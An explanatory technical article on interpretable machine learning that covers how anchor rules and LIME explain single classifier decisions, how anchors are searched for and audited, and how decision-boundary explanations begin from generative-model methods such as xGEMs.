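# Anchor rules and decision-boundary explanations: how they are built and whether they help people predict a model's decisions

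## Explaining a single decision and testing whether people can predict the next one

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. If the program is a neural network, it stores what it learns as a large set of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. A local explanation addresses this problem for one input at a time by describing why the model decided as it did. An anchor is a local explanation in the form of an if-then rule. A decision-boundary explanation is a short series of edits that turns the input into a similar one with the opposite prediction. Researchers have tested both on people, mostly by asking them to predict what the model will do with other inputs.

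*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a model rejected a loan application, from global interpretability, which means knowing the patterns a model follows in general. A local explanation can be short because it covers only a small region around one input, but a reader who wants to use it on a new case has to judge whether that case still lies in the region.

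Two classification tasks recur in this research. The first is sentiment classification, in which a model labels an excerpt from a film review as positive or negative. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used 10,662 excerpts and trained a network that labelled about 81% of the held-out ones correctly. The second task uses the Adult data, a public table of records about people, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its columns include age, education, marital status, occupation and weekly working hours. Hase and Bansal's version held 15,682 people, and their network classified about 83% of the held-out records correctly.

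Both models compute a score for each class and choose the class with the higher score. The evidence margin is the positive score minus the negative score. The decision boundary is the set of points in the input space where this margin is zero, and crossing it changes the prediction. (For text, moving through the input space means swapping words.) Inputs vary in how far they lie from the boundary. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), the paper that introduced the method, includes an Adult record that lies almost on it. The record describes a married blue-collar worker in his late twenties or thirties with a high-school education, to whom the model gave a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to the record flipped the prediction.

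### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition is sufficient for a prediction if the prediction holds whenever the condition does, and necessary if the prediction fails without the condition. A condition can easily be one without being the other. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) shows this with a toy model that has three features, each present (1) or absent (0). The model predicts "positive" when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5.

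An input with all three features present scores 0.6. Removing x₁ lowers the score to 0.2 and flips the prediction, so x₁ is necessary. (Mothilal and Tan use the legal term "but-for" cause, meaning that the outcome would have been different without the feature.) But x₁ is not sufficient, because it contributes only 0.4 on its own. The pair x₁ and x₂ is sufficient, because it reaches 0.5 whether or not x₃ is present. Although x₂ belongs to that pair, it is not necessary, because x₁ and x₃ still reach 0.5 without it.

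In logic, a sufficient condition must hold without exception. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a local sufficient reason as a set of features that, when fixed at their input values, keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. Few useful conditions on a sentence meet this definition for a neural network, because some odd combination of the remaining words will usually change the prediction. An anchor only has to keep the prediction the same with high probability, so *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) lists anchors as the probabilistic counterparts of the exact methods.

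Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, gave both ideas a probabilistic form. Let z be an input drawn at random from some chosen distribution, f(z) the model's prediction for it, and c a condition that z may or may not meet. Then

- the sufficiency of c for the prediction y is P(f(z) = y | c holds), the share of inputs meeting the condition that receive the prediction;
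- the necessity of c for y is P(c holds | f(z) = y), the share of inputs receiving the prediction that meet the condition.

With all eight combinations of the toy features equally likely, three of them are positive, and the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Condition | Sufficiency for "positive" | Necessity for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ present | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| x₂ present | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| x₁ and x₂ present | 1.00 | 0.67 |

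An anchor is meant to have a high value in the sufficiency column. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the review sentence is "This movie is not bad" and the anchor is "not" and "bad". If both words are present, the model predicts "positive" with a probability of at least 95%. If either word is missing, the rule doesn't apply, and the prediction may flip or stay the same. A reader who concludes that it must flip has mistaken a sufficient condition for a necessary one.

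Hase and Bansal write that a path across the decision boundary "may" reveal necessary conditions, and their caution is justified. Removing x₂ and x₃ together from the toy input lowers the score to 0.4, which makes the prediction negative. This proves that, given x₁, the positive prediction required at least one of the two, but it would be wrong to conclude that it required both. Text adds a further complication because an edit replaces the words it removes. A sentence that turns negative when "funny" becomes "dull" might have stayed positive with "witty".

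The terminology is not settled. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "sufficient reasons" to mean absent features whose presence would change the decision, which is nearly the opposite of an anchor.

### Where the altered inputs come from

The numbers depend on the choice to treat the eight combinations in the table as equally likely. Suppose instead that x₂ and x₃ are each present 90% of the time, independently. Then x₁ fails to bring about a positive prediction only when both are absent, which happens 1% of the time, so its sufficiency rises from 0.75 to 0.99. With a threshold of 95%, "x₁ present" becomes an anchor, even though the model hasn't changed.

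So every method of this kind, including anchors, boundary paths and LIME (below), needs a perturbation distribution, which is a rule for generating altered versions of an input on which to query the model. It is the easiest part of the method to overlook because the explanation shown to users doesn't usually include it.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the words in the candidate rule and replaced others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning, so that the altered sentences stayed coherent and kept their length. For tables, they held the columns in the rule fixed and drew the remaining values in each row together from a real record. This preserves correlations among the drawn columns, such as the one between age and occupation.

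Hase and Bansal generated the edited inputs for their tests somewhat differently. In an Adult record they changed one to three columns, choosing both the columns and the new values uniformly at random, so rare values were as likely as common ones. In a review they swapped words for near neighbours in a word-embedding space (a numerical map in which words of similar use lie close together) and tried to make no more than five changes. They conceded that the edited texts were often sentences no reviewer would write, but argued that a model will handle such inputs in some way and that they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour. That argument is more reasonable for someone probing a model for faults than for someone who wants to know how it will treat the next real review.

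### LIME, the usual comparison

Most tests of anchors and boundary paths compare them with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), two years before anchors. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to query the model and never looks inside it.

1. Represent the text as a list of its words, each present or absent.
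2. Generate altered versions by keeping random subsets of the words, and record the model's output f(z) for each.
3. Give each altered version a weight π(z) that shrinks quickly with its distance from the original.
4. Choose a small number K of words and fit a weighted sum g of their presence to the model's outputs, making Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible.

The result is a short list of words with a number for each. One screen from the study by Hase and Bansal, who set K to five, shows what a participant had to work with. The review called a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", and the weights were 0.15 for "look", 0.10 for "best", −0.08 for "teenagers", −0.12 for "they" and −0.18 for "cynical". They sum to −0.13. The baseline, which is what the fitted sum gives with none of the five words present, was 0.54. Together that makes 0.41, and because the sum approximates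 the probability of "positive", a value below 0.5 means a negative prediction. (The true label was positive, so the model was wrong.)

The participant then had to predict the model's output for an edited version in which "crass and deliberate" replaced "cynical and serious". Taking out "cynical" removes its weight of −0.18 and brings the total to 0.59, which would be positive. But "crass" is also a negative word, and if the model treats it much like "cynical", the prediction stays negative. The participant can't tell from the five weights how the model treats "crass".

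Ribeiro and colleagues described this weakness of their own earlier method as unclear coverage, because a reader cannot tell how far from the original input the weights still apply. In their example, the word "not" had a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", which would mislead anyone who applied that weight to "not good". They addressed this by using a rule with explicit conditions. They had also acknowledged a more basic limit in 2016, which is that no weighted sum will describe a model faithfully if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

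A large weight also doesn't guarantee that a feature is necessary or sufficient for the prediction, the two properties from the toy example. Mothilal and Tan tested the three features that LIME ranked highest for predictions on the Adult data. They let only certain features vary and searched for inputs with the opposite prediction. They found more such inputs by changing the features outside the top three than by changing any of the three, and they could easily flip the prediction while holding a top-ranked feature fixed, so the top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. The weights can still be correct, because each is an average effect over many altered inputs, but this result is a reason to doubt that people can use them to predict what a particular edit will do.

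### Predicting the model as a test of understanding it

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks for measuring whether people can predict a model's decisions. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and says how the input would have to change to produce a different one. Hase and Bansal altered the second task because open-ended answers are laborious to collect. Their participants saw an input, the model's prediction for it, and an edited version of the input, then predicted the output for the edited version. This is now the common form of the task. The edited version is called a counterfactual input whether or not the model's prediction changes. In Hase and Bansal's test the prediction changed half the time, so a participant who always answered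 "no change" would have scored 50%.

Simulatability is the degree to which people can correctly predict a model's decisions. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's decision, even when the model is mistaken. For the "cynical" review, the correct prediction is "negative", although the reviewer liked the film.

Tests of an explanation should measure how much it improves people's predictions, because people can often guess a model's output without one. Hase and Bansal's network was right on about 81% of held-out reviews, so on an ordinary sample, anyone who judged the sentiment correctly would predict the network's output about 81% of the time without knowing anything about the network. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which applies the counterfactual test to question-answering language models, has the predictor answer twice with the same information, except that the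 explanation is added the second time. In forward simulation, if the test input is the one explained, a participant can copy the answer from a LIME total of 0.41 without understanding the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues defended prediction as a test of understanding by arguing that people who are repeatedly confident and wrong about what a model will do can hardly claim to understand it. This is persuasive, but accurate predictions are weaker evidence that someone does understand, since they can come from habit or a lucky proxy. Counterfactual simulation guards against this better than forward simulation does, because participants have to work out whether a specific change matters to the model. The two tests may also favor different explanations. In synthetic studies, *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found robust explanations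 best for counterfactual simulation and sparse ones best for forward simulation under time pressure.

Simulatability also leaves out much of what people want from explanations. In a talk on their study, Hase and Bansal listed user trust and fairness among the other things that "quality" might mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat interpretability as a way to check such properties when nobody can fully formalise them. A model can be both easy to predict and unfair. One anchor in the 2018 paper, for a model that predicts re-arrest after prison, included the conditions "male" and "black". Someone who learned that rule could predict the model's decisions well for the people it covers, but would still have to decide for themselves that the model was unfit for bail decisions.

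Some direct evidence suggests that how well people predict a model can differ from how well they decide with its help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people plates of food and a simulated AI that judged fat content, explained either by similar plates or by a list of recognised ingredients. Participants asked to predict the AI scored 64% with each kind of explanation. Another group judged the fat content themselves, and when the AI's advice was wrong, they got 63% right with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredients. A prediction test alone would have missed this difference, and asking people which AI they trusted would have been more misleading, because the group making the decisions placed more trust in the AI that listed ingredients.

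Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a similar split in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. People who saw a model with only two features and visible coefficients predicted its output best, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients were also less likely to correct the model's large errors on unusual apartments. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, which suggests that the coefficients had drawn attention away from them. Both teams' results are evidence against assuming that people who predict a model better will also make better decisions with it. Neither team tested anchors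 or boundary paths, so it remains open how well those methods do on simulation tests.

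## How an anchor rule is found and where it fails

Rule precision and rule coverage measure how well an if-then rule captures a model's behaviour around one input. Rule precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original input. Rule coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule. Adding a condition usually raises precision but cannot raise coverage, so Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the largest coverage among those that are precise enough. To find it, they try many combinations of conditions and test each by querying the model.

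### The formal definition

The definition uses these symbols:

- x is the input to explain, and f(x) is the model's prediction for it.
- A is a rule, which is a set of conditions that are all true of x. A(z) equals 1 if another input z meets every condition and 0 if it doesn't.
- D is the perturbation distribution around x, and D(z | A) is the same distribution limited to altered inputs that satisfy A.
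- 1[f(z) = f(x)] equals 1 if the model gives z the same prediction as x and 0 otherwise.
- E stands for the average over random draws of z.

Precision and coverage are then

prec(A) = E[ 1[f(z) = f(x)] ], with z drawn from D(z | A)

cov(A) = E[ A(z) ], with z drawn from D(z)

Nobody can compute prec(A) exactly for an arbitrary model, because there are far too many altered inputs to query them all. Ribeiro and colleagues estimate it from a sample and build the uncertainty into the definition. An anchor is a rule for which

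P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where τ (tau) is the lowest acceptable precision and δ (delta) is the accepted risk that a rule passes although its true precision is below τ. If several rules pass, the best anchor is the one with the largest cov(A).

The two probabilities are easy to confuse. Suppose τ is 0.95 and δ is 0.05. The model may then give a different prediction for up to 5% of the altered inputs that satisfy the rule. There is also a chance of up to 5% that an unlucky sample made the rule look better than it is, and that the true share of exceptions is above 5%.

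The definition has to include coverage because precision alone is trivial to achieve. A rule that repeats every feature of x applies only to x, so it is perfectly precise but useless. In *Nothing Else Matters*, a short precursor to the 2018 paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) addressed this by looking for the shortest rule that was precise enough. Shorter rules are easier to read and usually cover more inputs.

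### Building a rule one condition at a time

A sentence of 20 different words has more than a million possible rules. The 2018 algorithm doesn't list them all and instead builds rules from the bottom up:

1. Start from the empty rule, which applies to every altered input.
2. Make candidates by adding one more condition (always one that is true of x) to each current rule.
3. Estimate how precise the candidates are by querying the model, and keep the B most precise.
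4. Check whether any of these B rules meets the definition of an anchor. Remember the anchor with the largest coverage found so far.
5. Go back to step 2, but drop every new candidate whose coverage is no larger than that of the remembered anchor. Stop when no candidates remain.

The pruning in step 5 is safe because adding conditions to a rule cannot increase its coverage, so no extension of a dropped candidate could be chosen as the final rule.

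Step 3 requires the most computation. Giving every candidate rule the same number of queries would waste most of them on obviously bad rules. Ribeiro and colleagues instead treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to identify the best one in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is an arm. To pull it, the algorithm draws one altered input that satisfies the rule and queries the model. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, so an arm's average reward is the precision of its rule.

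The algorithm that decides which arm to pull is KL-LUCB, which Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate. If a share p of n draws kept the prediction, the interval contains every value q for which

n · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a true precision of q would fit an observed share of p. The limit β is larger for a smaller δ, and it grows slowly as the draws accumulate. At each step, KL-LUCB picks the candidate with the highest estimate (the leader) and, among the others, the one with the highest upper limit (the rival). It draws one more altered input for each and updates both intervals. It stops once the rival's upper limit is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower limit. The chosen rule's precision is then within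 ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ.

The check in step 4 uses the same intervals. A rule passes if its lower limit is above τ and fails if its upper limit is below τ. If τ lies between the two, the algorithm keeps drawing samples. For example, with τ at 0.95 and β fixed at 3 to keep the arithmetic simple, a rule with an observed precision of 0.99 passes after about 120 draws, but a rule at 0.96 needs about 2,700.

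Keeping B rules at a time makes this a beam search. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe a greedy version that keeps only the best rule in each round. They move beyond it because it can't undo a bad early choice and because it returns the shortest anchor it finds without comparing coverage. In the beam version, KL-LUCB returns B candidates at once. With high probability, the worst of these is within ε of the worst member of the true top B.

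For all their examples and experiments they used the beam search, with τ = 0.95, B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. They described the last three as reasonable values and left an analysis of how much the choice matters to future work. A tolerance of 0.1 is loose, since it allows the search to prefer a candidate with a precision of 0.85 to one with 0.95. This affects which rules survive a round, but the final check against τ doesn't depend on it. (Anyone moving between the paper and software should watch the names. In the documentation of Alibi, an open-source toolbox that includes anchors, "tau" is the tolerance and "threshold" is the minimum precision.)

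### A worked example

Take the sentence "This movie is not bad", which the model labels positive. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the perturbation distribution keeps each of the five words with probability one half, independently, and replaces the others. Suppose also that the model labels as positive

- 98% of the altered sentences that keep both "not" and "bad",
- 40% of those that keep "not" and lose "bad",
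- 10% of those that keep "bad" and lose "not",
- 60% of those that lose both,

and that the other three words make no difference. Each of the four cases is equally likely, so the average over all altered sentences is 0.52.

| Rule | Rule precision | Rule coverage |
|---|---|---|
| empty rule | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| {this}, {movie} or {is} | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| {bad} | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| {not} | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| {not, movie} | 0.69 | 0.25 |
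| {not, bad} | 0.98 | 0.25 |

The first round has five one-word candidates. None comes near the precision threshold of 0.95, but the search keeps all five because its beam width is ten. The second round has ten pairs, and only {not, bad} reaches the threshold. Its coverage is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every three-word rule has a lower coverage, 0.125, so the search drops them all and ends.

On its own, "bad" looks almost as irrelevant as "movie", because it supports a positive prediction only when combined with "not". The search still finds the pair here by starting with "not" and adding "bad". But if two words in a long review matter only together, the search could drop both from the beam in the first round and never try the pair.

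With these coin flips, any rule of k words has a coverage of (1/2)ᵏ, so the shortest anchor has the largest coverage. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022), the first theoretical analysis of anchors for text, reports that the released code minimises length by default, because computing coverage takes a lot of computation and often no collection of documents is available.

They themselves define coverage differently, as the share of documents in a collection that contain all the anchor's words. In one of their examples, the anchor for a restaurant review is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its precision is 0.97, and 12% of reviews contain all four words, whereas the figure would be 6% if a coin flip decided whether each word was present. The 12% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know how often the rule applies.

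### What replaces the other words and columns

According to Lopardo and colleagues, the official code that Ribeiro released did not, as of February 2023, offer the replacement with similar words that the 2018 paper describes. By default, it makes copies of the text in which each word outside the candidate rule has a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. Users can also have a language model fill the gaps. Lopardo and colleagues concede that the placeholders produce meaningless sentences that can fool a classifier, but they analysed the default because they expected most users to rely on it.

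Alibi offers all three methods (placeholders, similar words and a language model). Each defines a different D, so the same rule for the same sentence and model can have three different precisions. Anyone who reports an anchor for text should also report the replacement method.

For tables, the method fixes the columns named in the rule and copies the others together from one real record, which breaks the correlations between the two sets of columns. If the rule is "relationship = husband" and the real record describes an unmarried woman of 19, the altered record changes her relationship to "husband" but leaves her female and unmarried. The model's answer for this altered record counts towards the rule's precision. In the formula, D(z | A) seems to mean a sample of people who really are husbands, which would be a different group.

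The search for an anchor can also fail when the data has numerical columns, because the method first sorts their values into bins. A condition is then "28 < age ≤ 37" rather than "age = 31", so even a rule that mentions every column lets the numbers vary within their bins, and the prediction may change as they do. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the search always succeeds in the end because a rule that matches x exactly is always an anchor, but a binned rule doesn't match the numbers exactly. According to the Alibi documentation, sometimes no rule reaches the threshold for this reason, and the library then returns the failing rule with the highest coverage. A user who doesn't check the reported precision could mistake it for a valid anchor.

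Odd inputs can still expose real faults. To explain a model that answers questions about photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues altered the words of the question and left the picture unchanged. When asked what animal was featured in one picture, the model answered "dog", and the anchor was the word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" No user would ask that, but the answer shows that the model's output depended little on the rest of the question. The researchers were more cautious about image classifiers, for which they pasted another picture over the parts of the image outside the rule. They wrote that the resulting explanations gave some insight but could not support comparisons between images.

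### Choosing several anchors that cover more

One anchor describes a small part of a model's behaviour, so a person who wants an overview has to read several. A random selection would contain many near-duplicates, so Ribeiro and colleagues use submodular pick, a procedure from their LIME paper, to choose K anchors that together cover as many inputs in a validation set as possible.

The procedure first takes the anchor that covers the most inputs, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered. Suppose three anchors cover 40, 35 and 20 inputs, the second shares 30 of its inputs with the first, and the third shares none. After the first anchor, the second would add only 5 inputs and the third would add 20, so the procedure picks the third next, even though it covers the fewest inputs overall. Coverage is "submodular", which means that an anchor never adds more to a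 set of anchors than it would add to a smaller part of that set. Because of this property, the procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with K anchors.

In the 2016 precursor, two anchors chosen this way covered 65% of the input space for the Adult data and 81% for a table of hospital patients used to predict readmission. The models were sums of 400 decision trees, too complex to read directly. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that both models behaved simply over much of the input space, which favours short rules, so these figures probably reflect the two tables more than what to expect in general.

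### Audits of how often anchors hold

The 95% guarantee applies to altered inputs drawn from D. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, have checked whether the prediction holds for every possible input that satisfies the rule, which is a much stricter standard.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked anchors for boosted trees, models that add up the scores of many small decision trees. They translated the whole model into logical constraints, then used a solver to search for an input that met the anchor's conditions but received a different prediction. The solver found such an input for more than 99% of the anchors on two of five datasets, and for more than 80% on two others.

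One of their examples comes from a table of animals. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same table meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. Their own method starts from the full description of the viper and tries to delete each feature in turn, keeping the deletion only if the solver proves that the prediction can't change. The six remaining conditions were no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. This rule has no exceptions, but it is longer than the anchor, and computing it requires access to the model's internals.

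An anchor with a precision of 0.95 is allowed exceptions, so a single counterexample, such as the toad, doesn't refute it. Nor does a 99% failure rate show that anchors fall short of their stated precision, because one counterexample is enough to fail the test. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, a 2023 review of this work, examines whether anchors satisfy the 2018 paper's informal statement that changes to the other features "do not matter". Taken literally, they don't, but the formal definition is weaker than that statement.

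Some of the counterexamples may also be inputs that could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracts background knowledge from the data, as rules about which values can occur together, and ignores counterexamples that violate those rules. This removed some counterexamples, but LIME, anchors and SHAP (another method that assigns a weight to each feature) still produced some incorrect explanations on most of the datasets. When an explanation had no exceptions, the solver could usually delete part of it without introducing any. Each unnecessary condition in an anchor reduces its coverage.

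Counting a rule's exceptions comes closer to measuring its true precision than searching for a single exception. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) cites earlier work that used model counting, which computes exactly or approximately how many inputs satisfy a rule and how many of those receive a different prediction. The review describes the resulting chance of a wrong prediction as significant. This is stronger evidence against the rules than the existence of a counterexample, but a plain count also assumes a particular distribution, because it gives every possible input the same weight, including combinations that are very rare in real data.

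For most users the relevant distribution is the one their future cases will come from. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines an anchor's precision over inputs in general rather than alterations of one input, and scores the method by averaging precision across anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues found an average precision of at least 93% when simulated users applied anchors to held-out records from the same three tables, much higher than in the formal audits. The definition of an anchor doesn't guarantee this result, which depends on how closely D resembles the data. The resemblance is closer for whole records than for text full of placeholders.

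### What the theory predicts for text

Lopardo and colleagues show one way an anchor for text can meet its threshold and still mislead. They studied whether anchors recover the reasons for simple models' predictions when those reasons are known in advance. To make the mathematics tractable, they assumed that the search examines every possible rule, that placeholders replace the removed words, and that the model receives each text as TF-IDF values, which are word counts weighted to give rare words more influence. In their experiments, the exhaustive search and the released code gave very similar anchors, and the results also held when a language model supplied the replacements.

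A word that the model ignores never appears in the anchor. For models that are simple if-then rules, the anchors are mostly sensible, but they can omit a word that occurs too often in the text.

An example shows why. Suppose that a model labels a review positive only if it contains both "great" and "fine", and that the review uses "great" five times and "fine" once. The coin flips treat each occurrence separately, so all five copies of "great" disappear with a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The rule {fine} therefore has a precision of 0.97 and passes. It is also shorter than {great, fine}, so the search returns it. A reader who applies "if the review contains 'fine', the model predicts positive" to another review without the word "great" will be wrong every time. The rule is accurate for alterations of this particular review because "great" nearly always survives in them. (LIME does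 not have this problem, since it removes all occurrences of a word together.)

For linear models, which add up a weight for each word, Lopardo and colleagues proved that the anchor consists of the words with the largest positive weights after adjusting for how rare each word is. In experiments on neural networks, they similarly found that the anchor picked out the words to which the model's output was most sensitive, again adjusted for rarity. So on a linear model, an anchor contains much the same information as the top of a list of word weights, but it also states when those words are enough for the prediction.

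### Long rules near the decision boundary

Anchors can become long near the decision boundary. For the blue-collar worker from the previous section, whose predicted probability was only 57%, it took nine conditions to anchor the prediction: country United States, low capital loss, white, husband, married, aged 28 to 37, male, high-school graduate and blue-collar occupation. The record as printed has twelve columns, so the rule left only three free (employer type, capital gains and weekly hours).

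When a prediction is a close call, almost any change flips it, so the rule has to fix nearly all the columns to reach 95% and covers very few other people. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that readers learn little from such a rule except that the prediction was a close call. They suggest that LIME may be preferable in these cases, although readers may still apply its weights too widely. They expect the same problem for classes that the model rarely predicts.

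Anchors can be far shorter when the input lies well inside its class. In the 2016 paper, an anchor for another Adult record had only one condition, that the person had no education beyond high school. An anchor can even be empty, which the Alibi documentation describes as typical of very imbalanced data. If a model gives 97% of all altered inputs the same prediction, a rule with no conditions already qualifies as an anchor. But a user who wanted to know why the model rejected one applicant learns only that it rejects nearly everyone.

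If the search worked well, a reader can therefore infer from a long rule, such as one with nine conditions, that the model's decision was close. But a flawed search can also produce a long rule, and the reader can't tell from the rule alone which happened.

### Anchors that contradict each other

Each anchor comes from a separate search around one input, and the definition allows two anchors with opposite predictions to apply to the same new case. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this was unlikely because anchors are precise by construction and submodular pick favours anchors with little overlap. If it happened, they proposed alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

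Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for such conflicts. They rebuilt the 2018 experiments on the same three tables (Adult, re-arrest after prison, and loans from the Lending Club website), trained four models on each, and computed an anchor for every record in the validation sets. For each pair of anchors with different predictions, a solver checked whether any possible input could satisfy both. Conflicts turned up in all twelve combinations. These are the shares of such pairs that overlapped:

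| Model | Re-arrest | Lending | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.25% | 1.18% | 3.27% |
| Boosted trees | 0.31% | 2.47% | 4.03% |
| Neural network | 0.52% | 1.07% | 3.61% |
| Logistic regression | 7.81% | 9.38% | 7.86% |

The percentages are mostly small, but the number of pairs is large. The anchors for the neural network on the Adult data contained 3,212 conflicting pairs.

Users may still rarely meet a conflict. Siala and colleagues counted a pair of rules as overlapping if even one possible input satisfied both, however rare. Their solver ruled out contradictions within one column, such as two different ages, but not implausible combinations across columns, so an input such as the female husband could make two rules overlap here too. They also compared all the anchors, whereas submodular pick would have shown a user only a few.

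The argument from precision can be made exact. Suppose that anchors A and B give different predictions and that both have a precision of at least τ under the same distribution. The model gives each input in their overlap only one prediction, so that input must be an exception to at least one of the rules. Exceptions make up at most a share 1 − τ of each rule's coverage, and therefore

overlap ≤ (1 − τ) · (cov(A) + cov(B))

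If two rules each cover 10% of inputs and τ is 0.95, they can contradict each other on at most 1% of inputs. High precision therefore keeps any one conflict small, as Ribeiro and colleagues said. The bound is weaker in practice because each anchor has its own perturbation distribution, and many small overlaps can add up across hundreds of anchors.

Two anchors can also conflict on every case the narrower one covers. Anyone who meets the nine conditions for the blue-collar worker has no education beyond high school, so the one-condition anchor from 2016 also covers them and makes the opposite prediction, an income of at most $50,000. The two papers trained separate models, so these anchors don't actually contradict each other, but the same thing could easily happen within one model. A narrow anchor can lie entirely inside a broad one with the opposite prediction, as long as it accounts for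 less than 5% of the broad one's coverage. A user who has both rules would do better to follow the narrow one, but this preference is not part of the definition of an anchor.

Siala and colleagues suggest that better models produce fewer conflicts. The re-arrest results fit this, since logistic regression had the lowest test accuracy (60%) and by far the most conflicts. But in the lending results, which don't fit, logistic regression had the highest share of conflicts even though its test accuracy (83.5%) was about the same as that of the other three models, and the least accurate model had the lowest share.

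### The cost of the search

Every round of the search tests each unused condition on many altered inputs, and every altered input requires a query to the model. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues reported times between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation. The time depends mostly on how long each query takes. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured 0.2 seconds per explanation for a small neural network on the Adult data. For Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classifying film reviews, the average was 513 seconds per explanation.

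MAnchors reduces this by reusing rules from earlier searches. During an ordinary search, it saves an intermediate rule with a precision of about 0.8. This rule is not precise enough to be an anchor, but it is broad enough to suit other inputs. When a new input resembles an earlier one, the method replaces each condition in the saved rule with the most similar feature of the new input. For example, if the saved rule was {best} and the new review is "He was really nice today", the starting rule becomes {nice}. The search then skips its early rounds and adds conditions to this rule in the usual way until the precision reaches τ. If no earlier input is similar enough, the ordinary search runs from the beginning.

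For Llama 3, the average time fell to 59 seconds, an 8.7-fold speedup, with 87% fewer samples. For the other models in the main experiments, the speedup was 1.7- to 2.1-fold. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to sampling taking up less of the total time when each query is fast.

The faster search produces rules that are somewhat worse for a reader. For Llama 3, the average rule grew from 4.3 words to 5.4 and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, because a rule borrowed from another input sometimes starts with a word that contributes little. Yu and colleagues had chosen their settings to keep the average increase in length below 25%. In another test, on film reviews with a smaller language model, Gemma-2-2B, the search ran 4.6 times as fast, but coverage dropped from 0.17 to 0.13.

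They set δ to 0.6, which they describe as the default for anchors, while the 2018 paper used 0.05. By the definition in both papers, a δ of 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that the precision reaches 0.95. The comparison between the ordinary and accelerated searches is fair because both used this setting, but the resulting rules have a much weaker guarantee than the one in the 2018 paper.

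## How a decision-boundary explanation is built

A decision-boundary explanation shows a series of edits to an input that flips the model's prediction, whereas an anchor lists conditions that keep the prediction the same. Hase and Bansal built their version for text and tables by adapting two image methods from 2018. Both use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new images resembling its training images. Their version has no such network, which causes some of its weaknesses.

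### Crossing the boundary with images

Changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can flip a classifier's prediction. The changed image, called an adversarial example, has crossed the decision boundary, but a viewer learns nothing from it about the classifier's reasons. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) therefore allowed only changes that a generative model could produce.

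Their generator G turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image. Similar codes give similar images, and most of these look realistic because G learned from real ones. An encoder does the reverse and finds the code for a given image. To explain how a classifier f labels an image x, the method looks for the code that minimises

L(x, G(z)) + λ · ℓ(f(G(z)), t)

Here t is the target class, L measures how far the generated image is from x, and ℓ is large as long as the classifier gives t a low score. The number λ sets how much weight the second term gets. The search then runs as follows:

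1. Encode x to get the starting code.
2. Move the code a small step in the direction that reduces the sum.
3. Decode the new code into an image and query the classifier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label switches to t.

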